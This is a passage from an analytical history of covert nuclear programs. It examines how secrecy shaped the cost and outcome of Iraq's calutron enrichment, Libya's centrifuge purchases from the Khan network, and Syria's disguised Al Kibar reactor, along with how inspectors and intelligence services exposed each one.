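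Davis and Kay's estimate for Tarmiya is also hard to reach from the known prices. The $165 million did not include the calutrons. Albright and Hibbs put the cost of a typical machine at over $1 million. Even at $5 million each, 90 machines would have cost $450 million, for a total of about $615 million. Davis and Kay may have included some of the research at Tuwaitha and the factories that made the parts, but they give no breakdown. "More than $1 billion" is only a lower limit, so Iraq's enrichment program could have cost several billion dollars. But estimates of the concealment premium based on the 1991 and 1992 figures will probably be too high.

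### Was secrecy the reason for the choice?

Iraqi officials gave some support to the idea that they chose calutrons to avoid notice. One advantage listed in the 1981 comparison was that the main equipment and software for calutrons were not on international export control lists. Officials also told inspectors that they rejected gaseous diffusion partly because they did not expect to get the supplies without attracting attention.

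Both points are weaker than they seem. Equipment free of export controls is easier to get whether or not the buyer has something to hide. Iraq ranked gaseous diffusion second in 1981 and worked on it for years before giving it up. The work slowed in 1987 or 1988 because the scientists were not getting results. Diffusion plants are enormous, so if secrecy had decided the ranking, diffusion should have come near the bottom.

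Most of the other advantages on the 1981 list concerned what Iraqi engineers could manage. Much of the science had been openly published. Calutrons are large, static machines, which suited an inexperienced team better than fast-spinning centrifuges, and Iraq could build the prototypes itself. If one machine broke down, the others could keep running. The list of drawbacks was short and accurate: long research before any significant production, high cost, heavy use of labor and wasteful use of uranium.

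Electricity was less of a problem for Iraq than for most countries. According to Davis and Kay, Iraq had cheap power and a large hydroelectric capacity that often went unused. Calutrons were still expensive for Iraq, but much less so than they would have been for a country short of power.

Jafar's background probably mattered as well. He had worked in Britain and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where he learned about accelerators and large magnets. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) reports that in 1979 he sent an engineer to CERN to ask how a particular large magnet was built. André Gsponer, a physicist on the same experiment, heard about the visit from a colleague and inferred that Iraq wanted to build calutrons. Iraqi documents also date related work to the 1970s. If he was right, Iraq was looking into the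 method before Israel bombed Osirak and before Saddam ordered complete secrecy.

Iraq's later work on centrifuges is the best evidence that it chose calutrons out of necessity. In 1987 a rival group left Jafar's organization and began working on centrifuges, partly because its members thought the calutrons were progressing too slowly. German engineers brought the group European designs from 1988, and it then progressed quickly, although it was still testing single machines when the war began. Iraq thus turned to centrifuges, which are easier to hide, as soon as it could get help, much as the National Academies would have expected.

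Jafar told inspectors that Iraq also chose enrichment over a new reactor because it would leave the country with trained people and useful industry. As head of the secret weapons program, he had a motive to give inspectors a benign reason, and this one does not explain why Iraq hid the work.

Secrecy still affected the decision by ruling out alternatives. A government that wanted highly enriched uranium for weapons could not order an enrichment plant from abroad and submit it to safeguards. Iraq chose the method its scientists understood best among those it could develop at home. Restrictions on centrifuge technology and Iraq's technical limits therefore account for most of the extra cost of calutrons over centrifuges, and concealment accounts for only part of it.

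### What secrecy cost after the choice

The effects of secrecy are easier to see in how Iraq carried out the program. *EMIS Procurement*, a 2003 case study by the Institute for Science and International Security, draws on interviews with senior Iraqi officials. (EMIS stands for electromagnetic isotope separation.) The officials said they built much of the electrical equipment themselves because large orders abroad might have alerted foreign governments. In one case they settled for a lower grade of material to avoid needing an export permit.

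Making parts at home slowed the program. Iraq could not produce suitable iron for the large magnets until June 1990, about four months after it began installing calutrons at Tarmiya. Until then, it ordered castings from European foundries. The castings were rough enough to give little sign of their purpose, and Iraqi factories machined them into their final shape. Nobody has separated the delays caused by secrecy from those any country would have had in setting up a new industry.

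Iraq seems to have avoided foreign help only where it judged that foreigners would learn too much or where it could manage without them. Its officials said that the main weapons project had refused such help because the risk of exposure far outweighed the technical benefit, but the project hired a Yugoslav company to build Tarmiya and bought more than a third of the iron for the plant's magnets in Europe. The centrifuge group took a great deal of help from German engineers.

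The duplicate plant at Ash Sharqat was probably Iraq's largest single expense due to fear of discovery. It might survive if an enemy found and bombed Tarmiya. Iraq had also considered putting nuclear plants underground but decided that it cost too much. A copy was cheaper because Iraqi engineers could reuse the Yugoslav plans, and building it without foreigners reduced the risk of a leak.

Iraq then found that it could not staff two plants at once. Trained people were already scarce at Tarmiya, and its copy at Ash Sharqat was so remote that the workers needed their own housing complex. In early 1990 the government decided to equip Tarmiya fully before installing any calutrons at Ash Sharqat. When the war began, Ash Sharqat was 80 to 90% built and had not enriched any uranium. Iraq had built it partly for secrecy and partly because it expected the second plant to double production eventually.

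### Disguising Tarmiya

Hiding Tarmiya itself seems to have cost little by comparison. Builders ran the power lines underground to conceal how much electricity the site used. The plant had no visible air defenses or rows of fences, although inspectors later learned that the whole surrounding area was a closed military zone. Large filters kept particles from escaping the chemical buildings. Such filters also protect workers and recover valuable material, so Iraq might have installed some even if it had not been hiding the plant.

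Iraq told the Yugoslav construction company that Tarmiya would make heavy military equipment, which explained the large halls and the high demand for power. The company had often worked for Iraq's arms industry and rarely asked what a building was for. Once it had handed over a group of buildings, its staff could not go back in, so they never saw the calutrons. They did notice that the Iraqi supervisor kept having to consult somebody else, and wrongly guessed that a company in Western Europe was behind the project.

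No source gives a separate cost for the buried lines, the filters or the cover story. These were presumably included in the roughly $165 million for buildings and power, or in Iraq's own spending on the site. Even if they had added 10% to the $165 million, that would have been less than $20 million, which is small compared with the cost of building a second plant.

### How inspectors found the calutrons

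Foreign governments knew before the war that Iraq was interested in centrifuges, but they do not seem to have known about the calutrons. They had a few clues. In 1989 American customs officers seized a shipment of pumps bound for Iraq because they doubted its stated purpose, and experts thought the pumps might be for enrichment. In December 1990 Iraq released Western hostages, some of whom it had held near nuclear sites. One official told Albright and Hibbs that particles recovered from these hostages pointed to calutrons, but American officials did not consider the evidence conclusive.

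During the war, analysts wrongly suspected that Tarmiya was a centrifuge plant or missile factory. They learned of its importance partly by luck, when an American plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. Large air raids followed on Tarmiya and on Ash Sharqat, whose buildings were identical to Tarmiya's. Copying the plans had saved Iraq money, but it probably made Ash Sharqat easier to recognize once Tarmiya had drawn attention.

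The ceasefire terms required Iraq to declare all its nuclear weapons work. Its declaration of April 27, 1991 left out both calutron plants, according to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*. Workers stripped equipment from the sites before inspectors arrived. At the end of May, Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and head of the program, ordered his staff to collect the documents and equipment that showed treaty violations. The staff moved these items among hiding places.

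The first inspection team reached Tarmiya in May. It saw that the plant could not have made missiles or held centrifuges, but it could not tell what the main building was for. The hall measured about 80 by 120 meters and had more than 100 one-megawatt transformers beside it. The site's own substation could supply 175 megawatts. Few factories need so much electricity for so little floor space, and the layout suited calutrons.

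A defector helped to solve the puzzle. He was a young electrical engineer who had trained abroad. When he went back to Iraq in May 1990 to fetch his family, he was forced to work on the program. He fled while the first inspection team was in the country and told American officials that Iraq had a huge calutron project. He knew many of the sites but had no direct knowledge of how much uranium they had produced. According to press reports, he said Iraq had made 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The inspectors' best estimate in July was at most 3 kilograms, but even that was far too high, as later evidence showed that Iraq had made only a few grams.

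American intelligence gave the inspectors places to look. Overhead images showed people burying large round pieces of metal, digging them up again and moving them by truck. The inspectors had always given at least six hours' notice before June 23, when they tried to enter a military site at Abu Gharaib and photographed crates through the fence. Iraqi officials kept them out until June 26, and by then the site was empty.

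On June 28 the inspectors arrived without notice at another military compound, near Fallujah. Guards again refused to let them in but allowed some of them to climb a water tower inside the fence, where they saw a convoy leaving by the back. Davis and Kay counted about 100 trucks; Albright and Hibbs give 60 to 80. Team members drove around the compound, caught up with the trucks and photographed calutron parts on them. Iraqi security men fired warning shots and searched the photographers, who kept the film. Iraq later assembled a different convoy and let the inspectors examine it. They took two days to establish that it was not carrying what they had photographed.

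Davis and Kay believed this was the first no-notice on-site inspection ever. It worked partly because calutrons are hard to move. A single magnet with its coil weighed more than 50 tons, so even a few hours' warning was valuable to Iraq, and inspectors who arrived unannounced could catch the parts on the road. By contrast, the Americans who visited Dimona in the 1960s gave Israel weeks to prepare.

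Under pressure from the Security Council, Iraq admitted on July 7 that it had three enrichment programs, which it said were civilian. Inspectors reached Ash Sharqat on July 15. In September they found documents in Baghdad that described work on a bomb, and in October Iraq acknowledged that it had studied how to build one.

Iraq hid its centrifuges for longer than its calutrons. Bombers never found the research site at Rashdiya or the planned production site at Al Furat. In 1991 Iraq told inspectors that the centrifuge work was a small effort at Tuwaitha, and it revealed much more only after Kamil defected in 1995. A calutron plant could escape notice while nobody was looking for one, but it was much harder to hide once inspectors arrived.

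### Why experts had dismissed calutrons

Most experts thought no country would use calutrons to make a bomb, because the United States had tried them and switched to a cheaper method. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that intelligence agencies also expected to detect such a large and power-hungry plant at an early stage. These assumptions left little reason to restrict the parts or search for the machines. Even after inspectors had begun to uncover Iraq's calutrons, some experts found it hard to believe that Iraq had relied on them.

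They confused the best method in general with the best method available to Iraq. Calutrons were a waste of money for the United States once it had gaseous diffusion, but Iraq had neither gaseous diffusion nor working centrifuges. A 1982 report from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, had warned that calutrons might appeal to a country with plenty of cash, spare electricity and a large labor force, but its list of 20 countries that had studied the method did not include Iraq.

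The belief that a calutron plant would be detected was more reasonable, but it applied to a plant in full operation. Tarmiya had only eight calutrons running, and Albright and Hibbs suggest that it escaped detection because large-scale production had not begun. Seventy or more machines would have released far more heat, which infrared sensors might have detected. Iraq's success in hiding an unfinished plant does not show that it could have hidden one in full operation for years.

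Davis and Kay think experts also underestimated how far computer controls and modern manufacturing could improve a wartime design. Iraq's results only partly support this criticism. Its machines had better controls than those at Oak Ridge, but they kept breaking down and produced a small fraction of what their designers intended. The experts were largely right that calutrons would be slow, costly and troublesome, but they wrongly assumed that this would deter Iraq.

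Gsponer and his colleagues suspect that Western governments knew about the calutrons and found it useful to say nothing. They note that several physicists had noticed Iraq's interest in the method and tried to warn officials. But a warning that officials didn't act on is weak evidence of a deliberate cover-up. The wartime bombing suggests that the planners did not know about the calutrons, since they took Tarmiya for a different kind of plant and discovered its importance only after a stray attack. Davis and Kay offer a more modest political explanation. The United States favored Iraq in its war with Iran, and officials at the IAEA were annoyed with Israel over Osirak, so neither may have been eager to look closely at what Iraq was building.

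## Libya's purchase of a centrifuge plant from a smuggling network

Unlike Iraq, which had tried to build its own equipment for enriching uranium, Libya tried to buy it. Between 1991 and 2003 it ordered gas centrifuges, and eventually a whole enrichment plant, from a smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who had set up Pakistan's secret enrichment plant. Although centrifuges were a much better method than Iraq's calutrons and Libya did not have to invent anything, it never enriched any uranium.

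### Money without engineers

Muammar Qaddafi took power in a coup in 1969, and his government soon had plenty of oil money but few scientists. According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, a scholarly account of the pressure on Libya to disarm, his envoys asked China in 1970, Pakistan in 1977 and India in 1978 to sell them a finished bomb. All three refused. From about 1973 to 1979, Libya also gave Pakistan's nuclear program between $100 million and $500 million in return for "full access" to it, but seems to have received only training for some of its staff.

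Libya ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, and its safeguards agreement took effect in 1980. Soon afterward it began secret work on centrifuges with the help of a foreign expert, who stayed until 1992. According to the fullest official history of the program, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), Libya said this work never produced an operating centrifuge. In 1986 Libya bought a plant for processing uranium from a Japanese company through an intermediary. The parts came without assembly instructions, and Libya never operated the plant.

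Khan met a senior Libyan official in January 1984. Libya told the IAEA that Khan offered to sell centrifuge technology and that Libya declined because it lacked the people to use it. *They Will Laugh at Us* says that Khan was the one who declined, for much the same reason.

### The Khan network

In the 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the European consortium whose designs he is believed to have stolen for Pakistan. *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007) says he probably also took a list of about 100 suppliers. He used some of these suppliers to equip Pakistan's plant and later to sell the technology abroad.

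The network was a loose group of business associates. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, count at least 50 key members. B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, handled Libya's orders and paid the suppliers. Several European engineers who had sold equipment to Pakistan arranged for the parts to be made. They included Gotthard Lerch, a German living in Switzerland, and Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer who worked with his sons Urs and Marco.

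About half a dozen key workshops made or assembled centrifuge parts, according to Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*. The best known was in Malaysia. The IAEA lists 13 countries whose companies or people took part in making and shipping the equipment. David Albright told an audience at the Carnegie Endowment (2010) that most of the companies did not know what they were contributing to. Goods often passed through countries with weak export controls, with papers that named a false end user, according to the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*.

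Splitting up the work this way kept most suppliers from learning much. It also meant no one outside a small group of middlemen could tell whether all the parts would ever make a complete plant.

### What Libya ordered and what arrived

Libya made its first deal with the network in 1991. It received drawings and some components for the L-1, the older of the two centrifuge designs that Khan sold it, but no complete machines. Libyan officials felt the information was not worth what they had paid. In 1992 the UN Security Council put an embargo on Libya over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland, and much of the equipment got stuck in storage in Dubai. Some of it went to Iran instead. Iranian scientists told the IAEA that they had seen the equipment in Dubai and received part of it.

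Libya went back to the network in 1995. Two years later it received 20 assembled L-1 centrifuges and components for another 200. It did not successfully test one until October 2000. Technicians then began to build three small cascades, groups of linked centrifuges that enrich uranium step by step. In April 2002, with none of the cascades finished, Libya moved the equipment to another site "for security reasons".

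Libya's big order was for the L-2, a more advanced centrifuge. It received two in September 2000, ordered 5,000, and later raised the order to 10,000. The table compares what Libya wanted with what it had when it gave up the program in December 2003.

| Item | What Libya sought | What arrived | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-1 centrifuges | Number not published | 20 assembled machines and parts for 200 more | Tests of single machines; no complete cascade |
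| L-2 centrifuges | 10,000 | Two machines, then many parts but no rotating ones | No complete machines from the main order |
| Uranium in gas form | 20 tonnes, in early talks | About 2 tonnes | Not used in any test, according to Libya |
| Piping system to feed the centrifuges and collect the product | One | Nothing | In containers at a South African factory until September 2004 |
| Weapon design | Documents | Documents, in late 2001 or early 2002 | No sign of any work based on them |

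Other accounts give smaller numbers for the plant. The Carnegie Endowment's summary of Albright's talk mentions 6,000 centrifuges. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reported that the South African piping was for 1,000, but the piping may have been for only part of the plant. The IAEA's figure is the most reliable because inspectors checked Libya's statements against payment and shipping records and interviewed members of the network.

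Investigators did not know at first why the rotating parts were missing. In June 2004 a State Department official told the Arms Control Association that the suppliers might have duped Libya, the parts might have gone back to the sender, or a third party might have them. By 2008 the IAEA had concluded that Libya never received them. The network had planned to make the rotors, the cylinders that spin, in South Africa, but the factory there could not get the right steel. The thousands of other L-2 parts could not make a working centrifuge without rotors.

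### What Libya paid

American officials said in March 2004 that Libya had paid the network at least $100 million (Arab News, *Libya Paid Qadeer $100m in Nuke Deal*, 2004). A White House spokesman warned that the network's finances were "deliberately complex" and that the government did not have a complete picture (Fox News, *Energy Dept. Displays Libyan Nuke Equipment*). Libya gave the IAEA detailed information about its payments, but the IAEA's 2008 report does not include a total. *They Will Laugh at Us* says that Libya spent "hundreds of millions of dollars" trying to solve its technical problems, a figure that presumably covers more than the payments to Khan.

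If the network had delivered everything, $100 million would have been a low price. Even with the whole sum assigned to the 10,000 centrifuges, it comes to $10,000 each. Iraq spent at least ten times as much on enrichment. The final price would probably have been higher, since Libya may not have finished paying by 2003. But overpaying was less of a problem for Libya than how little it received. It got no separative work at all, so no concealment premium can be calculated.

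### How indirect buying raises the cost

Buying through the network meant paying its middlemen. Tahir offered Gerhard Wisser, a German-born engineer in South Africa, $1 million to find a factory that could make the piping. That fee was about 3% of the value of the finished system, which a South African official later put at about $33 million. But Wisser was one of several people taking money. A German arrest warrant accused Lerch of receiving $4.25 million for helping Libya. At the Tinners' trial in 2012, Swiss judges presented evidence that the family had received 22.5 million Swiss francs from Tahir, roughly $15 million at the exchange rates of the time. Some of that paid for goods, and nobody has published how much Khan and Tahir kept.

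Research on North Korea suggests that these fees rise with the risk of getting caught. In *Evaluating Sanctions Enforcement and Policy Options on North Korea*, Park (2017) told the US Senate about his research with Jim Walsh of MIT on the state trading companies that buy for North Korea's weapons programs. Sanctions made it riskier for Chinese middlemen to deal with these companies, so the middlemen charged higher commissions. These commissions attracted "more capable, professional middlemen", and North Korea became better at buying banned goods. Two months earlier, Park (2017) had told a House subcommittee that North Korean managers also evaded sanctions better by working directly with local middlemen.

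Neither testimony includes the size of the fees. If Park and Walsh are right, a higher concealment premium does not always mean a less effective program, because some of the extra money buys better service. They found that China's anti-corruption campaign accidentally did more damage than sanctions, because it removed officials who were partners in the trade, whereas sanctions had mainly raised the price of their help.

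Libya had much less control over its suppliers. Wisser passed the piping job to Johan Meyer, who owned an engineering company near Johannesburg. Tahir refused to meet Meyer and told Wisser to relay questions by telephone. The drawings from Pakistan were so poor that Wisser had to lend Meyer an engineer to improve them. Meyer knew he was building part of an enrichment plant but not who it was for. In May 2003, about three years after he started, two men who said they were Egyptian spent a week testing the system. Meyer gave them a list of questions, including who would receive the system, but never got an answer.

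The workmanship may still have been good. Meyer's lawyer called the system "a work of art", and the two visitors evidently accepted it, because another payment arrived soon afterward. *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles*, published by the Institute for Science and International Security, shows Urs Tinner taking care over the quality of the metal for centrifuge parts. Delivery was a worse problem, and some of the parts never reached Libya. Meyer's system sat in 11 shipping containers for more than a year while he waited to hear where to send it. A machine tool for making rotors went from Dubai to South Africa, stood in Meyer's factory for months, went back to Dubai and finally reached Libya.

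In the 1980s, another intermediary sold Libya detailed but incomplete designs for four nuclear facilities, including a small plutonium separation plant. When the IAEA examined the designs 20 years later, the most sensitive parts were missing, and the numbering suggested that Libya had not received all the boxes. Some of the engineers who drew the plans said they knew the work was secret but not who the client was.

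An ordinary customer could have withheld payment or sued, but Libya could do little without revealing what it was buying. The Washington Times (2004) reported that Libya paid in advance for special tubes from South Africa that Lerch then could not supply. Libya had also been disappointed by the 1991 deal, yet it went back to the same sellers four years later because hardly anyone else would have sold it centrifuges.

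The last problem was assembling the machines. Legitimate suppliers of industrial plants often send staff to install the equipment and stay until it works. The Khan network provided training, but Libya still took more than three years to successfully test one L-1 machine, even though 20 had arrived already assembled.

### Secrecy or a weak state?

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who interviewed Libyan officials, thinks the program failed mainly because the Libyan state was too weak to run it. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016), she argues that dictators who concentrate power weaken the institutions they need for complicated projects. She thinks this happened in both Iraq and Libya, but that the problem was worse in Libya. Qaddafi had dismantled most of the state in the 1970s. Libyan scientists often failed to come to work, and the government had too few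 of them to fire anyone. Some expensive equipment broke and nobody could fix it. Staff left other equipment in its boxes because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would ruin it.

Libya's declared civilian nuclear program did not go much better than its secret weapons program, which suggests that secrecy did not cause most of the waste. An IAEA mission sent to help the civilian program, quoted in *They Will Laugh at Us*, found it lavishly funded but with equipment "idling because of the shortage of personnel". Sand clogged the pipes of the research reactor, which Libya had bought openly from the Soviet Union. According to The New York Review of Books, the IAEA also sent instructors to teach nuclear physics and engineering, who gave up because nobody came to their lectures.

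Iran also bought centrifuge technology from Khan in secret, but it went on to enrich uranium. It had more engineers and industry than Libya, and could use incomplete deliveries as a starting point for making its own centrifuges. According to the Los Angeles Times, Khan's associates had to put together a ready-made plant for Libya because it could not build one itself.

Both comparisons support Braut-Hegghammer. Weak institutions probably wasted more of Libya's money than secrecy did, and even a complete set of L-2 parts might have stayed in its crates. But the two causes are hard to separate. A country with few engineers needs a supplier that will deliver a finished plant, install it and repair it, and secrecy ruled out every supplier that could be trusted to do so. A more capable state would have suffered less from buying in secret. Some losses had little to do with the quality of Libya's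 staff. Better staff could not have supplied the missing rotors or recovered the money for the tubes, and moving the half-built cascades in 2002 would have set back any team.

In a talk summarized by VCDNP, a research center in Vienna, Braut-Hegghammer also argued that neither Qaddafi nor Saddam Hussein made nuclear weapons his top priority. If so, lack of interest caused some of the delay. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Libya's order for 10,000 centrifuges, but it fits the 1980s better, when Libya turned Khan down and left the Japanese equipment unused.

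### How American and British intelligence exposed the network

Western governments had known about Khan for decades. Breivik and Toft report that Dutch intelligence was watching him in the early 1970s and that American officials persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him, so they could see what he did next.

The CIA eventually recruited the Tinners, but it is not clear when. Dawn's *Swiss family used to thwart N-supplies, says NYT* cites unnamed officials who said the CIA had paid the family $10 million over four years. Some reports date Urs Tinner's recruitment to 2000 or 2001. Friedrich Tinner told the Swiss court that he had made the first contact himself. The family's $1 million contract with a CIA front company is dated June 18, 2003, and Albright and Rietz, who attended the trial, note that Friedrich's answers made it sound as if the work began only that year. The judges thought the Tinners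 had acted mainly out of fear and a desire for money at a time when Tahir was slow to pay them.

On October 4, 2003, a German freighter, the *BBC China*, left the Suez Canal for Libya while an American satellite tracked it. At the request of American intelligence, Italian authorities diverted it to the port of Taranto, where they removed five containers. The containers held thousands of centrifuge parts from the Malaysian workshop. According to press reports cited by Morocco World News (2012), the tip came from the Tinners.

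The American and British governments kept the seizure quiet for weeks while they learned more. In November Malaysian police detained Tahir, who described suppliers in several countries but left out South Africa. Investigators found the South African branch through shipping records for the machine tool, which had been shipped repeatedly. When police raided Meyer's factory in September 2004, they found the containers and five trunks of designs and photographs. Wisser had urged Meyer to melt down the equipment and burn the drawings, but Meyer had been reluctant to destroy his client's property.

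The IAEA's inspectors played little part in the discovery. They visited Libya's declared reactor, but Libya hid its centrifuge work from them for about 20 years. Even after promising to tell them everything, it did not disclose its dealings with Khan before 1995. The inspectors learned of these only in 2007, from members of the network. Albright (2023), in *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer of Nuclear and Nuclear-Related Technology*, found that the Tinners' technical advice and training had been "all but invisible to authorities" for years. Shipments of parts are easier to detect than advice and training, which may be why the program was discovered only as Libya began to import on a large scale.

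### Why Libya gave up

Libya announced on December 19, 2003, that it would give up its nuclear weapons program. The following month the United States flew out about 25 tonnes of equipment.

President George W. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney credited the invasion of Iraq that March. Cheney often pointed out that Libya made its announcement only five days after American soldiers had captured Saddam Hussein. Their case is plausible, because the United States had just overthrown one Arab ruler whom it accused of seeking such weapons, and Qaddafi had reason to fear he would be next.

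*They Will Laugh at Us* accepts that the invasion made American threats more credible but argues that this was not enough. Libya had taken such threats seriously since 1986, when American aircraft bombed it and hit one of Qaddafi's homes. It continued its program because it believed the United States wanted to remove Qaddafi whatever he did. On this account, Libya changed course because it came to believe that giving up the program would end the punishment. Washington had dropped its demand for a new regime, and secret talks in 2003 kept out people who might have wrecked a deal. The record of those talks suggests that Qaddafi was ready to give up the program before Saddam's capture, and that seeing Saddam on television made him hesitate.

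This is strong evidence against Cheney's claim about the five days, but much weaker evidence against the influence of the invasion, which came nine months earlier. The talks were already under way when the *BBC China* was seized, so the seizure cannot have started them, but it probably helped to conclude them. Libya tended to admit only what the Americans and British already knew, and after October they could show that they knew a great deal.

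Qaddafi does not seem to have thought he was trading away junk, though some historians think he was. Libyan leaders believed in 2003 that they were a few years from a weapon, and NTI's *Libya Nuclear Chronology* (2011) records that Qaddafi was still telling other heads of state in 2009 that Libya had been close. The IAEA's inspectors, however, had found no sign that Libya had started work on a weapon and concluded that it lacked the means to make the components.

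## Syria's disguised reactor at Al Kibar

From about 2001 to 2007, Syria built a reactor for making plutonium near Al Kibar, in its eastern desert, and disguised it as an ordinary building. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on September 6, 2007, shortly before it could start operating. Syria had help from the government of North Korea, which had already built a reactor of this kind, while Libya relied on smugglers and spent some of the same years waiting for parts they never delivered.

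### What Syria was building

In the 1990s President Hafez al-Assad tried to buy research reactors from Argentina and Russia, but the deals fell through under American pressure, according to *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012), an article based on interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials. American intelligence later dated Syria's nuclear cooperation with North Korea to about 1997. U.S. officials presented their evidence in April 2008 in the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (U.S. government, 2008).

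The reactor closely resembled the one at Yongbyon that makes North Korea's plutonium. It used graphite to slow the neutrons and carbon dioxide to carry away the heat. Its fuel was natural uranium, so Syria did not need an enrichment plant. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) estimates its heat output at 25 megawatts or more. The National Academies thought a state would need ten times that output to make ten significant quantities of plutonium a year, so the Syrian reactor could have made roughly enough for one weapon a year.

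Nobody has published what the reactor cost. American officials said North Korea took part for cash but would not say how much. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026) cites the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman, who wrote that Iran financed the project and that Israeli and American intelligence disagreed over whether Iran knew what its money was for. The American briefing did not name Iran as a partner.

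### How Syria disguised the reactor

The reactor at Yongbyon is easy to recognize from above by its distinctive outline, tall thin stack and separate cooling tower. At Al Kibar, the builders finished the main reactor hall and then changed its outline by adding thin outer walls and a light false roof. The Jerusalem Post compares this outer shell to a shoebox placed over the structure. The site lay in a canyon, and an earth bank blocked the view from the canyon floor.

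Other familiar signs of a reactor were missing. *Extensive Camouflage Dupes Experts* (2008) reprints a Washington Post account of a study by David Albright and Paul Brannan of the Institute for Science and International Security. They found that much of the building was underground, the power lines seemed buried, and the reactor drew its cooling water from the Euphrates instead of using cooling towers. They thought it had low vents instead of a tall stack.

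Some of these features may have had nothing to do with secrecy. The IAEA pointed out that other reactors of this type are partly underground or have no cooling tower. The river was less than a kilometer away, so it was an obvious source of cooling water. The IAEA also listed sparse population and stable ground among the things engineers normally look for in a reactor site. The false walls and roof are the clearest evidence of disguise, since the reactor did not need them.

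### What the disguise cost

The false walls, roof and earth bank were probably cheap compared with the reactor, which had a steel-lined vessel of reinforced concrete and heavily shielded rooms for the heat exchangers. Burying power lines costs more than hanging them from pylons. The excavation may have cost more than all these measures, but nobody has worked out how much of it was for concealment.

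Syria also gave up some safety. Arms Control Wonk's *Syria's Short Stack* (2008) explains that the stack at Yongbyon vents carbon dioxide from the circuit that cools the reactor core. A tall stack lets gas disperse before it reaches anyone on the ground. If Albright and Brannan were right about the low vents, the staff at Al Kibar would probably have breathed in more of any radioactive release. The reactor never ran, so this danger remained hypothetical.

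Syria gave up little electricity by building Al Kibar without a visible power connection. North Korea officially rates its similar reactor at only 5 megawatts of electrical output, and Al Kibar had no equipment for generating electricity. But the missing connection left Syria without a civilian explanation if anyone identified the reactor, whereas Israel could say that Dimona was for research. American officials judged that Al Kibar was unsuitable for producing electricity and less suitable for research than facilities Syria already had, which helped convince them that it was for weapons.

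Secrecy also made the work less convenient. Bergman, as cited by Al Majalla, reports that Brigadier General Mohammed Suleiman, who ran the project for President Bashar al-Assad, distrusted electronic communications and had sensitive messages put on paper, sealed with wax and carried by motorcycle. A former director at Syria's military research center recalled that staff went to the site for specific tasks and learned nothing outside their own fields. These rules must have slowed the work, though the sources don't include an estimate of the delay.

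Finally, Syria left the reactor poorly protected. SIPRI's *Water supply to the Syrian bombed site* (2015) notes that the site had no security fence or perimeter protection. A satellite analyst who saw anti-aircraft missiles there would have known that the building was important. Missiles might not have saved it anyway, because the Israelis jammed Syria's air defenses during the raid and say that Syria did not fire a single one. But the false roof that disguised the reactor gave it no protection against bombs, while a plant buried under a mountain, like the one Iran built later, has some protection even after the state's enemies find it.

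### What satellites could and could not show

The Americans knew for years that something was going on between Syria and North Korea. The table shows how their knowledge grew.

| Date | Evidence | What it established |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2003 | Contacts between North Korean nuclear officials and senior Syrians | Probably nuclear cooperation, at unknown sites |
| 2005 | Indications of a joint project in Deir ez-Zor province | The region, but not the site or the type of work |
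| 2005–2006 | Satellite images of the region | A large building of unknown purpose |
| Spring 2007 | Photographs from inside and outside the building | A nearly finished reactor |

Other intelligence raised the first suspicion, and analysts then searched satellite images of the area. They found the building but could not tell what it was. Ogle Earth (2008) quotes a report by the Institute for Science and International Security in which an American expert calls it "odd and in the middle of nowhere". Intelligence officials labeled it an "enigma facility".

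The disguise succeeded partly because the analysts looked late. The only good older images they found showed a building that was already complete on the outside. Regular photographs from 2001 onward might have shown the reactor hall before the false walls covered it. Al Kibar is therefore strong evidence that disguise can defeat occasional observation, but weaker evidence that it would work at a site photographed regularly throughout construction.

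Israel knew even less at first. Amos Yadlin, who headed Israeli military intelligence in 2006, told the broadcaster Al Sharq in 2026 that Israel had then known "5 or 6 out of 100" about Syria's nuclear activity and its links with North Korea.

### The photographs

In early March 2007, by Makovsky's account, Israeli agents entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, while he was in the city for an IAEA meeting. In less than an hour they copied the contents of his computer, including about three dozen color photographs taken inside the building. Some of the photographs showed North Korean workers.

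In their book, Michael Bar-Zohar and Nissim Mishal give another account, in which the agents broke into a Syrian official's laptop at a London hotel in July 2007. The photographs must have first come from somewhere else, because Israel had already shown them to American officials in April. Yadlin said only that Israel had carried out "an operation with a Syrian scientist". The American officials refused to say how they got their copies.

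President George W. Bush wanted the evidence checked carefully, because American intelligence had been badly wrong about Iraq's weapons four years earlier. Analysts matched the windows, doors and other openings in the photographs to those in the satellite images. Some of the photographs, taken before the false walls went up, also showed the pattern of tubes in the top of the reactor, which resembled the pattern at Yongbyon. According to a former official, a CIA team assigned to challenge the finding concluded that the building was either a nuclear reactor or a fake one.

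The satellite images were still useful for confirming that the photographs were genuine. By then it no longer mattered how well Syria had hidden the building's shape. Suleiman had kept the reactor secret even from senior officers and sent his messages by courier, but the photographs were on a computer in a foreign city, and a better false roof would not have prevented that.

American intelligence had high confidence that the building in the photographs was a reactor but low confidence that it was for weapons, because nobody had found a plant to separate the plutonium or any work on a warhead. Officials still believed it was for weapons and could think of no other use for it, but they rated their confidence low because they had so little direct evidence. Bush told Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, that he could not justify an attack without a firmer finding, and proposed an ultimatum to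 Syria instead.

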